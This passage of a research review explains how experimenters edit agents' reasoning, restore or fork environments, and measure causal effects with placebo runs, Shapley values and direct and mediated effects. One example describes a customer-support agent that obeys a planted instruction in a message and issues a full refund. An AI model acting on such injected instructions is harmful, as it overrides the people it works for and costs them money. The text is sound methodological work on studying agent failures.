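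None of the four modes can run the full experiment. Intervention lets the user edit the agent's earlier visible text but runs no tools. Turn replay runs tools, but the only change it allows is an extra prompt after the tool results. Branching at turn 5 resamples all of that turn's reasoning, not just the sentence about the parser.

### Reasoning that outsiders can't edit

AgentLens also can't change the reasoning itself. Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in "thinking blocks", each with a cryptographic signature that lets Anthropic detect changes. As Dreadnode explains, the API rejects a request if the reasoning has changed or the signature is missing. AgentLens users can edit only the visible text, the tool results and the system prompt.

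The rules have become stricter since that documentation appeared in March 2026. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* says that on newer models the check also covers everything before a thinking block, so a request fails if the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message has changed. This applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026. The stated aim is to make it harder to train another model on Claude's reasoning without permission, which the article calls distillation.

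Developers can have the interface drop the affected blocks, so that the request succeeds and the model answers without them. That is of little use in an experiment. If the experimenter changed the result of turn 4 and continued from turn 9, the agent would also lose its reasoning from turns 5 to 8, and the experimenter could not tell which change had altered its behaviour.

Sharing trajectories between laboratories has also become harder. Anthropic's technical page, also titled *Preserved thinking*, adds that, for some models, nobody can reuse a block outside the original account and those linked to it. If a second laboratory with an unlinked account sends such blocks, the request still succeeds but the model never sees them, so the laboratory could continue a shared trajectory without realising that the agent had lost its earlier reasoning. The response lists the dropped blocks, and a harness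 should save that list.

With Claude Opus 4.5, Wang and colleagues could at least insert a reasoning block at the start of the visible reply. But Anthropic's models from version 4.6 onwards reject any request in which the developer has written the start of the model's reply.

Other providers also keep reasoning in encrypted form. Google's *Thought Signatures* and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* both require developers to return the encrypted record of a model's reasoning exactly as they received it. Tool calls with Gemini 3 models fail without this record, according to Google's *Thought Signatures*. OpenAI's API can pass reasoning from one turn to the next as encrypted content, according to its reference page *websocket events*.

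Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and change any sentence in its reasoning, which is why so much of the evidence comes from models such as those of Qwen and DeepSeek. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks services that host the company's own open-weight model to return the raw reasoning by default and to accept it back on later turns. Developers of closed models can presumably run the same experiments internally, but outsiders can't use this method to check whether the findings hold for the closed models that most people use.

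### Getting the environment back to turn 5

One way to restore the environment is to start from the beginning and repeat every recorded action. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in OpsWorld, a simulation they built of an online retailer's back office, with customers, orders, refunds, support tickets and stock in three warehouses. The whole state is one data structure, and the result of a tool call depends only on that state and the call's arguments. As the harness repeats the actions, it checks that every result matches the original byte for byte before it changes anything. It also stores a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of each task's starting state, and rejects a task if the program that generates it has since changed.

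The failed runs in their main test averaged 66 steps, so exact agreement is a demanding check. Their interventions replace an action but leave the reasoning unchanged. The harness discards free text from the replacement so that whoever proposes it can't pass the agent a message. Of the 13 models that proposed replacements, the best raised the agent's success rate by 51 percentage points over a placebo run.

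*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) reran agents' recorded commands on real code repositories, using a fresh container (an isolated software environment) each time. The return codes, which indicate whether a command succeeded, matched in 99.99% of 11,702 cases. But return codes wouldn't reveal a change in the wording of a test log. *ControlScope* (2026) describes a stricter check that covers the tool calls, their arguments, their results and the final files. It handles file timestamps separately because they change every time the harness runs.

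Forking avoids the repetition. The harness saves a snapshot of the environment at the chosen point and starts each continuation from a copy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, give a definition. Let *s*ₜ be the state at step *t*, σ the operation that takes a snapshot, and ρ the operation that restores one. The environment is forkable at horizon *h* if running any fixed sequence of *h* actions from

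ρ(σ(*s*ₜ))

gives the same distribution of trajectories as running it from *s*ₜ. In a deterministic environment, the resulting states have to be identical. An environment with some randomness can also qualify, provided that restoring it doesn't change the odds.

Li and colleagues use forks to train a coding agent. At up to four points in a run, they restore the state, have the model take a different action, and let it continue to the end. The training procedure uses the difference between the two final results as a measure of how much the original action helped. They kept only the 3,472 tasks that behaved consistently across three reruns. This makes the forks more reliable, but it excludes projects with erratic tests, which real agents also have to deal with. Training with forks took 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 for the same number of ordinary runs.

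A third option, which suits agents that only read, is to reuse the logged text and restore almost nothing else. The agent in *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) answers questions by searching a fixed index of Wikipedia, which its actions don't change. The researchers deleted one document that the agent had read, kept the rest of the logged prefix, and reran the agent from there. They repeated this for each document the agent had read across 1,000 questions.

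One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A fresh model couldn't have answered from that passage, but the agent needed the name for its next search. By the researchers' measure, about 36% of the documents were useful in this indirect way.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues edited evidence because they regard the model's underlying reasoning as neither observable nor "cleanly manipulable". They attribute any change in the agent's behavior to the deleted document alone, which is too strong because they acknowledge that a model can vary from run to run even at temperature 0. A rerun also has to restore the list of documents already shown, because their search tool never shows the same document twice.

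At turn 5, the coding agent has only read files and run a test, so a logged prefix would nearly be enough to restore the episode, though even a test can leave temporary files behind. Once the agent has rewritten part of the parser, the experimenter has to repeat the agent's actions or fork the environment.

### Checking that the restoration worked

Restoring an episode can fail without producing an error. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a harness that restored AppWorld by copying its database files back. The running program kept using its own copy of the database in memory instead of the restored files. Nothing crashed, and only a direct comparison of the restored state with the saved one exposed the fault. After the researchers reset the in-memory database, all 25 restored copies in their test matched the saved state.

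Comparing final scores is a poor substitute for such a check because it can miss differences between restored copies. In another environment in the same study, restored copies of an episode sometimes diverged but always received the same final grade, because the scripted agent retried each action until it succeeded.

The number of replays that pass depends on what the experimenter compares. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes several levels of comparison, including the final decision, the set of tools used, their order, their arguments and the results they returned. Two runs of the coding agent could call the same tools in the same order but open entirely different files. In archived AppWorld runs, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a gap of 26 cases under a strict comparison, which shrank to four discrepancies and one unmeasured case when only the final database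 and the evaluator's result were compared. The looser check isn't necessarily better, since the study also found that the original checks left out relationships in the state that mattered when an agent continued.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested their harness before using it. From each test state, they ran five restored copies and one uninterrupted continuation under a fixed script, and required all six to end in the same state with the same grade. All 200 test states passed on AgentCE-Bench, a planning benchmark, and all 20 passed on AppWorld. Because AppWorld had only 20 test states, its true pass rate could still be as low as 83%, at the 95% confidence level.

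### What no harness can undo

If the coding agent emailed a colleague at turn 3, restoring the files won't recall the email. Dreadnode warns that turn replay can't reverse network requests or commands that change anything outside the working directory. Repeating the recorded actions is even riskier, because it would send the email again for every continuation. A snapshot avoids repeating those actions, but each continuation could still send new messages.

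Live websites cause a different problem, because a page that the agent read at turn 3 may have changed by the time the experimenter restores the episode. The prefix would contain the old version, but the agent would get the new one if it opened the page again. It might then change its plan because the page had changed, regardless of the edit.

Researchers mostly avoid these problems by using simulated or isolated environments. In OpsWorld, refunds, cancellations and emails count as irreversible for the agent, but they only change entries in a simulated database. This makes the experiments safe and repeatable, but it leaves less evidence about agents that work with real accounts and live services, where a change in behaviour could do the most harm.

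### When the text changes and the world doesn't

Even a perfect restoration can give misleading results if the edited text disagrees with the environment. An edit at turn 9 that shifts the blame to the time-zone table contradicts both the earlier tool results and the parser file, which the agent rewrote at turn 7. If the agent then behaves oddly, it may be following the new text or reacting to the mismatch.

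Pakhomov and colleagues tested the effects of such mismatches. On AgentCE-Bench, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values and committing them. The researchers stopped 319 episodes after the agent had committed a wrong value and handed each to another model, either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5. The wrong value stayed in the environment throughout, and only the text varied. They measured what share of the next few unsolved squares held the right value at the end.

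With the original text, the models got 50% of those squares right. When the researchers added a note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, the score rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. When they instead rewrote the old tool call and its result so that the agent appeared to have committed the correct value in the first place, the score was 44%, lower than with no edit.

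Less than half of the loss came from the square that the history marked as done, which the model presumably skipped. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the rest. The two edits also differed in more than whether they were true. The note came from the user and implied that work remained, while the rewritten call appeared to be the agent's own and implied that the work was finished.

Their AppWorld experiment also varied the environment. They stopped 65 episodes just after the agent had changed a database, for instance by sending an email in one of the simulated apps. They then either kept or reversed the change and, independently, showed the model a message saying that the action had succeeded or failed. The table gives the share of tasks that the models then completed.

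| Message in the agent's history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The models did better when the message, whether it reported success or failure, matched the database. A false failure message also led to repeated actions. In tasks where the original action had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of continuations after a false failure message, but in only 4% after a true success message. Some of this may be due to wording, because the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed and the success message included nothing comparable.

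These experiments changed tool calls, results and notes, but not reasoning. The same problem should still arise when someone edits retained reasoning that describes work already done. Editing current reasoning before its tool call runs is safer because the agent hasn't yet acted on it. For edits made after the call runs, an experimenter could borrow the AppWorld design and run the edited text twice, once with the files as the agent left them and once with files that match the new text. If the effect appeared only with the mismatched files, the mismatch would be the more likely cause.

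### Recorded results can't replace live tools

An experiment could use fewer resources by answering the edited agent's calls from the original record instead of running live tools. This works only while the agent keeps making the same calls. If the edited coding agent requests the time-zone table at turn 5, the record can't supply it, because it contains only the parser's source code.

Gonuguntla measured how soon such a record stops being valid when one model takes over from another. The experiment ran two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, on real software bugs. Each run was branched at 30% and 70% of its length and continued with either the other model or the same one. After an early switch, about three quarters of runs departed from the record at the next action, and only 3% to 8% of the record's remaining actions came before the first difference. After a late switch,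 that share was 34% to 39%. Anyone who scored the new model against the record would have judged most of its decisions in situations that never arose.

Gonuguntla also tried predicting the outcome of each switch from the new model's own recorded run on the same bug. This method predicted failure in all three cases where the switch led to success, and it predicted success in only two cases, both of which failed. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of these five cases. The models solved at most 3% of the bugs in their ordinary runs, so this comparison is based on very few successes, but the findings about actions come from hundreds of continuations.

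Changing one sentence is a much smaller intervention than changing the model, so an edited agent would probably follow the record for longer. But even when models continued their own records at temperature 0 without any edit, the larger one diverged about half the time and the smaller one more than 90% of the time. If the tools are deterministic, a harness can safely reuse recorded results up to the first call that differs. From that call on, it needs live tools in an environment restored to that exact point.

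## Defining the effect of an edit

With a harness that has live tools, an experimenter can change a sentence and collect many continuations, but must then choose what to compare them with. A poor choice can make an edit appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose the coding agent's recorded run ended in a failed patch. The experimenter corrects a spelling mistake in the reasoning at turn 5 and lets the agent continue ten times, and six of the continuations end in a working patch. Compared with the recorded run, the correction seems to have raised the success rate from zero to 60%. But the agent may succeed six times in ten from turn 5 without any edit, in which case the recorded failure was bad luck and the correction made no difference.

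### A causal model of a run

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes an agent's run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

The state sₖ is all the text the model reads before it decides. The action aₖ is a random draw from π(· | sₖ), the model's probabilities for each possible action in that state. The observation oₖ is the tool's result. The outcome y is a score from 0 to 1 for the whole run, by a rule the experimenter chooses. For the coding agent, y could be 1 if the final patch passes the tests, or 1 if the agent ever writes to the time-zone table.

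An intervention, written do(·), changes one part of this model, and the agent then makes every later decision again. Because those decisions are random, the result is a distribution of outcomes. Shah defines five interventions.

| Intervention | What the experimenter does at step *k* | A version for turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Resample a decision | Draws the action again from the same model | The model chooses again which file to open |
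| Force an action | Sets the action by hand | The agent opens the time-zone table |
| Force an observation | Replaces the tool's result | The agent reads "file not found" instead of the parser's source code |
| Edit the context | Changes the history that the model reads | The reasoning from turn 2 disappears |
| Swap the model | Uses another model from this step onwards | A smaller model takes over |

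An edit to retained reasoning is an edit to the context. Current reasoning is harder to place, because the sentence about the parser and the call that opens the parser come from the same model call, so both belong to a₅. To study one without the other, the experimenter has to split the action into reasoning r₅ and a tool call c₅:

r₅ ~ π(· | s₅), then c₅ ~ π(· | s₅, r₅)

Replacing the sentence sets the reasoning, r₅, but lets the agent choose the tool call, c₅. Forcing the whole action would also set the tool call, so the experiment could no longer show whether the call depends on the reasoning.

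*Project Ariadne* gives each reasoning step its own variable, sₖ, and writes an edit to that step as do(sₖ = s′ₖ). It scores the effect as 1 − S(a, a*), where S is the similarity between the original answer and the new one. This notation describes the edit well, but the score uses only one original answer for comparison. If an agent's answers vary a lot between runs, any edit would get a high score, even a spelling correction.

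### Why an irrelevant step seems to matter

Shah's basic measurement has the same weakness, which the paper acknowledges. The method keeps the actions before step *k* as recorded, resamples step *k*, lets the agent continue many times, and compares the rate of bad outcomes with the recorded run. But the agent also makes every later decision again, so when an irrelevant early step is resampled, the agent may choose differently at the later step that did matter. The early step then appears to have an effect. Running more continuations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

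Shah's remedy is to look for the "point of commitment", the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Resampling a later step no longer rescues the run. In one example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a planted instruction to give a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Resampling the confirmation can't undo the refund, and the call that issues the refund follows almost automatically from the decision, so the decision is the point of commitment.

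The point of commitment this rule identifies can depend on how many continuations the experimenter runs. A late step with a small effect counts only if there are enough runs to distinguish that effect from zero. Without enough runs, the rule places the point of commitment at an earlier step.

A rescued run also doesn't show what caused the original failure. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied failures in which software between the agent and a program had altered the agent's command, for instance by removing quotation marks. Resampling a step produced a successful run in 12 of 67 such failures, and in 29 of 53 failures where nothing had altered the command. An experimenter who looked only at the rescues would have blamed the agent's decision in both groups. Shah's model has no variable for this software, so resampling can't identify it as the cause.

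For edits to reasoning, a simpler remedy is to compare edited runs with placebo runs. Canale and Soulis subtract the average outcome after the original action from the average outcome after a replacement action, using five fresh continuations for each. The subtraction removes from the estimate both the agent's chance of recovering by itself and any effect of restarting it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to sentences of reasoning, comparing 100 continuations that keep a sentence with 100 that resample it. Measured this way, correcting the spelling at turn 5 would have no effect on average, although any single experiment would still show some difference by chance.

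### Steps that matter only together

Suppose the coding agent submits a bad patch only if it both misreads the bug report at turn 3 and decides at turn 5 to skip a test. The two mistakes then share responsibility for the failure, but studying one step at a time can't show this. Each step looks fully responsible if the experimenter always keeps the other mistake in place, and seems to matter little if the other step is free to vary and rarely goes wrong.

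Shah uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Let v(S) be the rate of bad outcomes when the steps in set S keep their recorded actions and the agent remakes all other decisions. A step's Shapley value is the average increase in v from adding that step to the set, over all possible orders of adding the steps.

In Shah's artificial test, the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong, and a third step is irrelevant. Shah divides a total of 0.91 among the steps, which implies that each relevant step goes wrong 30% of the time. The rate of bad outcomes is then 0.09 when neither relevant step is forced to go wrong, 0.30 when one is and 1 when both are. Forcing a step to go wrong adds 0.21 if it is forced first and 0.70 if it is forced second, for an average of 0.455. Shah's estimates from sampled runs were 0.44 and 0.45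 for the two relevant steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one.

Resampling one step at a time would give 0.70 for the later relevant step and 0.91 for the earlier one, because the agent also repeats the later step when the earlier one is resampled. These add up to 1.61, well above the 0.91 available.

The method suits reasoning that repeats itself. If the agent blames the parser at both turn 2 and turn 5, deleting only one of those sentences may change nothing, even though deleting both changes a lot. But estimating each v(S) requires many live continuations, and the number of possible sets doubles with every step, so Shah samples orderings of the steps within a fixed budget. Some sets also keep a late action while changing the early ones that led to it, which can produce an incoherent episode. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* points out that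 Shah validated the approach on only two artificial models.

### Total, direct and mediated effects

An edit can affect the outcome in more than one way. The new sentence at turn 5 might lead the agent to open the time-zone table, and what it finds there might determine turn 6. The sentence could also stay in the context and influence turn 9 directly.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives four definitions that help separate these routes. In the formulas below, y_rec is the score of the recorded run, a′ₖ is the new action at step *k*, and E is an average over everything left to chance.

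TE_fresh(k) = E[Y | do(aₖ := a′ₖ), fresh random draws after k] − y_rec

TE_shared(k) = E[Y | do(aₖ := a′ₖ), recorded random draws after k] − y_rec

DE(k) = E[Y | do(aₖ := a′ₖ), recorded actions after k] − y_rec

ME(k) = TE_shared(k) − DE(k)

The first two are total effects, since all later actions can respond to the change. Under fresh randomness, the agent makes new random draws at each later step. Under common random numbers, it uses the same draws as in the recorded run, so a later action can differ only because of the change at step *k*. Sharing draws between two runs of a language model takes some care. DE is the direct effect, which remains when the experimenter holds every later action as recorded. ME is the mediated effect, the part of the total effect that disappears when later actions can't respond.

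Mahale obtains a′ₖ by resampling. With a replacement sentence, the experimenter supplies the new text, but the four formulas work in the same way.

### Mahale's four-step chain

Mahale tests the definitions on a chain small enough to calculate by hand. Its steps have the numbers 0 to 3, and each produces either 0 or 1:

- Step 0 is a coin flip with no influence on anything.
- Step 1, a retrieval, is a coin flip that matters.
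- Step 2 is another coin flip with no influence.
- Step 3 is a tool call that acts on the retrieval. It copies step 1 if a random draw u₃, between 0 and 1, is below q = 0.9, and otherwise does the opposite.

The outcome is y = w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₃, with w = 0.5, so the retrieval affects y both directly and through the tool call. In the recorded run, the coin flips were 0, 1 and 1, and u₃ was 0.770. The tool call therefore copied the retrieval, and y was 1.

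With fresh randomness, resampling the inert step 0 also reruns the retrieval, which then averages 0.5. The tool call and y also average 0.5, so the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Resampling the retrieval itself gives the same averages and the same effect. Resampling step 2 leaves the retrieval at 1 and reruns only the tool call, which averages 0.9. The average of y is then 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so the effect is −0.05. Resampling the tool call also gives −0.05.

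Under common random numbers, resampling either inert step changes nothing else, so both effects are 0. Resampling the retrieval gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. Because u₃ is still 0.770, the tool call copies the retrieval and y equals it too, so the average y falls from 1 to 0.5 and the effect is −0.50. If the experimenter instead holds the tool call at 1, y is 1 or 0.5, with an average of 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 is mediated by the tool call.

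| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, common random numbers | Direct effect | Mediated remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2, inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Mahale proves that, under fresh randomness, the inert step 0 and the retrieval get identical scores on every run of this chain, so no cut-off could separate them. This happens because the score subtracts a single recorded outcome from an average. When placebo runs are the comparison instead, still under fresh randomness, the same equations give 0 for both inert steps, −0.45 for the retrieval and −0.05 for the tool call. Placebo runs can therefore separate an inert step from a decisive one without common random numbers. Common random numbers are particularly useful for estimating what would have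 happened in this run with the same random draws.

Mahale also applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the chain. Under the rule, the answer was the tool call every time, but the retrieval had the largest total effect under common random numbers in 52 runs. As Mahale says, both answers are defensible. The tool call was the last point at which the outcome could still change, and the retrieval accounted for most of the difference in the outcome.

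### When a zero doesn't mean no influence

On about one run in ten, u₃ is 0.9 or higher and the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. One is then 1 and the other 0, so y is 0.5 whatever the retrieval was. Under common random numbers, the decisive retrieval therefore has a total effect of exactly zero on these runs, just like the inert steps. Its direct effect is 0.25 in size, but the mediated effect cancels it. Mahale tried six values of w and found exact zeros only at 0.5. Partial cancellation is probably more common in real agents. For example, a sentence might make the coding agent more likely to choose a bad fix and also more likely to run the test that catches it.

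Cancellation also makes it misleading to report what share of an effect later actions carried. Mahale changes the outcome to y = 0.2a₁ − 0.8a₃, so that the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. For the same recorded run, the total effect of the retrieval is +0.30, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated remainder is +0.40, which is 133% of the total. It is better to report the effects separately, with their signs.

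The exact zero also depends on an assumption about randomness that nobody can check from the agent's behaviour. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) note in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that different models of the hidden randomness can fit the same behaviour but give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose the tool call in the chain instead gives 1 whenever u₃ is below 0.9 after a retrieval of 1, or below 0.1 after a retrieval of 0. The probabilities don't change, but if the recorded retrieval was 1 and the tool call was 0, changing the retrieval to 0 now leaves the tool call at 0. The total effect of resampling the retrieval becomes −0.25 instead of zero. An effect under common random numbers therefore depends partly on how the experimenter shares the draws. The placebo comparison doesn't depend on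 this, and it gives the retrieval an effect of size 0.45 even on the runs where common random numbers originally gave exactly zero.

The measured effect can also be zero because a step always makes the same choice. If Mahale sets q to 1, the tool call always copies the retrieval. Resampling the call returns the recorded action, so every measured effect is zero even though the call still determines half the score. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often resampling changed the step. The same problem arises if the coding agent writes "the fault is in the date parser" in every resampled continuation. An experimenter can still replace that sentence by hand, but the new text is likely to be off-policy.

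### Holding later actions fixed

A direct effect can depend on continuations that the agent would hardly ever produce. In Mahale's simulation, the agent would have made the held tool call about 90% of the time when resampling left the retrieval unchanged, but only about 10% of the time when resampling changed it. The direct effect is determined by the cases where the retrieval changed. With q at 0.99, the figure for those cases is only 1%. Averaging over changed and unchanged retrievals hides this problem because the average is about half for any value of q. The more strongly later actions depend on an earlier step, the less realistic it is to hold them fixed when that step changes.

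For the coding agent, this would mean a transcript in which it blames the time-zone table and then opens and rewrites the parser. Also, a sentence can't change a file by itself. If the experimenter keeps every later tool call and the final answer as recorded, the final patch can't change, so the direct effect on it is zero by construction.

The direct effect becomes informative if the experimenter leaves one later decision free. For example, they could change the turn-5 sentence in the text the model reads, keep the rest of turns 5 to 8 as recorded, and see which tool the model calls at turn 9. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* classifies such an edit to retained reasoning, with the environment unchanged, as targeting a "controlled direct effect" of what the agent is shown. To measure the total effect, the experimenter must branch the episode before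 the original event, or change the history and the environment together.

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes controlled from natural direct effects. He describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment's natural direct effect is zero, because we measure it with aspirin held at its untreated level, which is none. Its controlled direct effect isn't zero if we fix aspirin at some dose for everyone, because the treatment then works.

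Suppose aspirin alone doesn't help this patient either. Then the indirect effect, from taking aspirin without the treatment, is also zero, yet the treatment and aspirin together cure the patient. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general. Mahale's mediated remainder therefore includes any effect that needs both routes at once. For example, the coding agent might rewrite the time-zone table only if it has opened the file and can still read its own sentence blaming it.

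Triantafyllou and colleagues separate the effect an action has through later decisions from the effect it has through the environment. In a simulated hospital case, a clinician follows an AI system's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment fails. Overriding the recommendation would have given an estimated 82% chance of success. Of those 82 percentage points, about 37 come through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and about 45 through the patient's condition. For the coding agent, a similar division would separate changes in its decisions from changes in the files it works on.

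The later text is easier to hold fixed when there is only reasoning. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove one piece of reasoning, keep everything after it as written, and measure how much less probable each later piece becomes. This method takes far less computation than resampling because it needs no new continuations. It measures how strongly one piece supports another in an existing text, but not what the model would have written instead.

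The choice of definition can change which sentences look important. Bogdan and colleagues compared several measures on 20 pieces of mathematical reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter model. Calculations shifted the answer most when the model had to answer immediately after each sentence, but planning and expressions of uncertainty mattered more when it could continue reasoning, presumably because it would often have done the calculations anyway. They also estimated direct effects by blocking the model's attention to a sentence. These estimates correlated only weakly with the total effects on later sentences, averaging 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

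An experiment can also edit the question and estimate how much of the effect on the answer passes through the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) does this by changing a hint in the question. More of the hint's effect usually bypassed the reasoning when the hint was in the question's metadata, but more usually passed through the reasoning when black squares conveyed the hint. This shows how a hint reaches the answer, but measuring the effect of rewriting a particular sentence requires a separate experiment.

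### Matching the definition to the question

| Question about the turn-5 sentence | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Does the agent act on what it has just written? | Total effect on the next tool call, compared with placebo runs |
| Does the sentence change the rest of the episode? | Total effect on all later actions, compared with placebo runs |
| Did it make the difference in this recorded run? | Total effect under common random numbers, with the direct effect beside it |
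| Does the agent still use the sentence at turn 9? | Direct effect on the turn-9 tool call, with earlier actions and files as recorded |
| When could deciding again no longer rescue the run? | Point of commitment |
| Does it matter only together with another sentence? | Shapley value |

Comparison with placebo runs is the best default for most experiments on reasoning. It lets the agent respond freely and doesn't require control over the model's random draws. The measured effect includes anything the agent does to undo the edit, such as writing a deleted idea again, whereas the strict measure of Macar and colleagues excludes continuations in which this happens.

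## Separating the edit's effect from chance

Two placebo runs from the same prefix can open different files, so a difference between one edited run and one placebo run may not be caused by the edit. The experimenter needs to know how often such differences occur without the edit, and needs enough runs to tell whether the edit makes them more common.

### Why two unedited runs differ

Most of the variation comes from sampling. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Later probabilities depend on the tokens already drawn, so one different draw can change everything after it.

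Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) measured how soon repeated runs differ. They combined three open models with two agent frameworks and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on 500 software bugs, for 60,000 trajectories. For one of these coding agents, two runs first differed at a median of token 5, or token 56 with temperature zero.

An agent may take the same action even when its wording differs between runs. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, restarted a coding agent four to six times from each of ten points in three episodes. At five of the points, the agent used the same tool on the same target every time. In one episode, the next action was the same in every run at the first and last points tested but varied at the two in between. The experimenter therefore has to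 measure the noise floor with placebo runs at the same point as the edit.

Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, which can change with the number of requests a server processes in a batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied tokens the software picks. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd. When the lab used software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

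Researchers who run their own models can use that remedy, though a new graphics card or software version can still change the output. Users of a commercial interface usually can't control which other requests share their batch.

Temperature zero can also change how well an agent performs. The agent that first diverged at token 5 solved 31.4% of the bugs at its usual temperature but 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, was hardly affected. An effect measured at temperature zero may not hold at the temperature people use.

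Bjarnason and colleagues give an example of chance variation that looks much like an edit to reasoning. Two runs at temperature zero wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a web framework. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

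The paper attributes the opposite outcomes to this difference in phrasing. That could be right, but one pair of runs can't establish it, because the runs could also have diverged at any later token. Perhaps each search is about equally likely after either phrase. To find out, someone would have to restore the episode at token 94, write in each phrase, and collect many continuations of both.

Tool outputs can also vary between runs, because a test may depend on the clock or a search may list its results in a different order. He et al. fixed the time zone, language settings, terminal width and random seeds, and forced tool outputs into a set order. They then re-ran 100 actions three times each and got byte-identical results. Canale and Soulis note that models behind a commercial interface drift over time, while an experimenter can keep an open-weight model fixed at one version. Alternating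 edited and placebo runs helps keep a change in the model from looking like an effect of the edit, as it would if all the placebo runs happened in one week and all the edited runs in the next.

### Placebo runs for actions and for reasoning

In ReplayRCA, the benchmark by Canale and Soulis that replaces one action in a failed run, the score of a replacement is

ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

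Here *t* is the step, a′ is the replacement and aₜ is the agent's own action. Each arm has *k* = 5 continuations, and Yⱼ is 1 if the *j*-th one completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The second term is the placebo.

The placebo corrects for a good deal of luck. When the researchers restarted the failed runs at random steps and left the agent's own action in place, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo term, a useless replacement could have been credited with much of that success.

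They also calibrated the benchmark before using it. They began with 143 candidate runs, 78 failed and 65 successful, and restarted each one five times at its first irreversible action, again with the original action in place. They kept a failed run if at most one of its five restarts succeeded, and a successful run if at least four did. This left 62 failed runs and 41 successful ones, 103 in total.

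Calibration makes effects easier to detect, because outcomes vary least when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. But five restarts are a rough filter, since a failed run with a true 40% chance of recovering would still pass about one time in three. The retained failures recovered in 3.5% of the calibration restarts, which is probably too low because they were kept only if they rarely recovered. Scoring therefore requires fresh placebo runs, which Canale and Soulis use.

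The filter could do more harm in a study of reasoning, because it removes the episodes in which the agent's choice is uncertain, and a sentence of reasoning may well matter most in those episodes. Researchers could instead keep them, run them more times, and report them separately.

In the edited arm of the coding agent experiment, the experimenter restores turn 5, writes "the fault is in the time-zone table", discards the rest of the turn and lets the model continue. The matching placebo arm repeats these steps but keeps the original sentence, "the fault is in the date parser". The experimenter must discard the recorded tool call in the placebo arm too, because keeping it would leave the agent nothing to decide and guarantee that the arm matched the record.

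Everything except the edit has to be the same in both arms, including any message that tells the agent to carry on. He and colleagues require that message to be byte-identical because it is part of the model's input.

This placebo accounts for chance and for the restart, but not for the effect of reading text that the model didn't write. To control for that, the experimenter can add a third arm that rewords the original sentence without changing its meaning, for example as "the date parser is where the fault lies". The rewording should come from the same source as the time-zone sentence. If both sentences shift the agent's actions equally, the shift isn't due to the change in meaning.

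### How many runs an effect needs

Here is an invented example. In 40% of placebo continuations, the coding agent's next action differs from the recorded one. In edited continuations the figure is 55%. The edit has apparently changed the action in an extra 15% of cases. With *n* runs in each arm, the usual 95% interval around this difference is about

± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/n + 0.55 × 0.45/n)

With 20 runs per arm, the result is 15 ± 31 percentage points, so the edit could have made the recorded action more likely or had three times the apparent effect. With 200 runs per arm, the result is 15 ± 10 points, a range that excludes zero.

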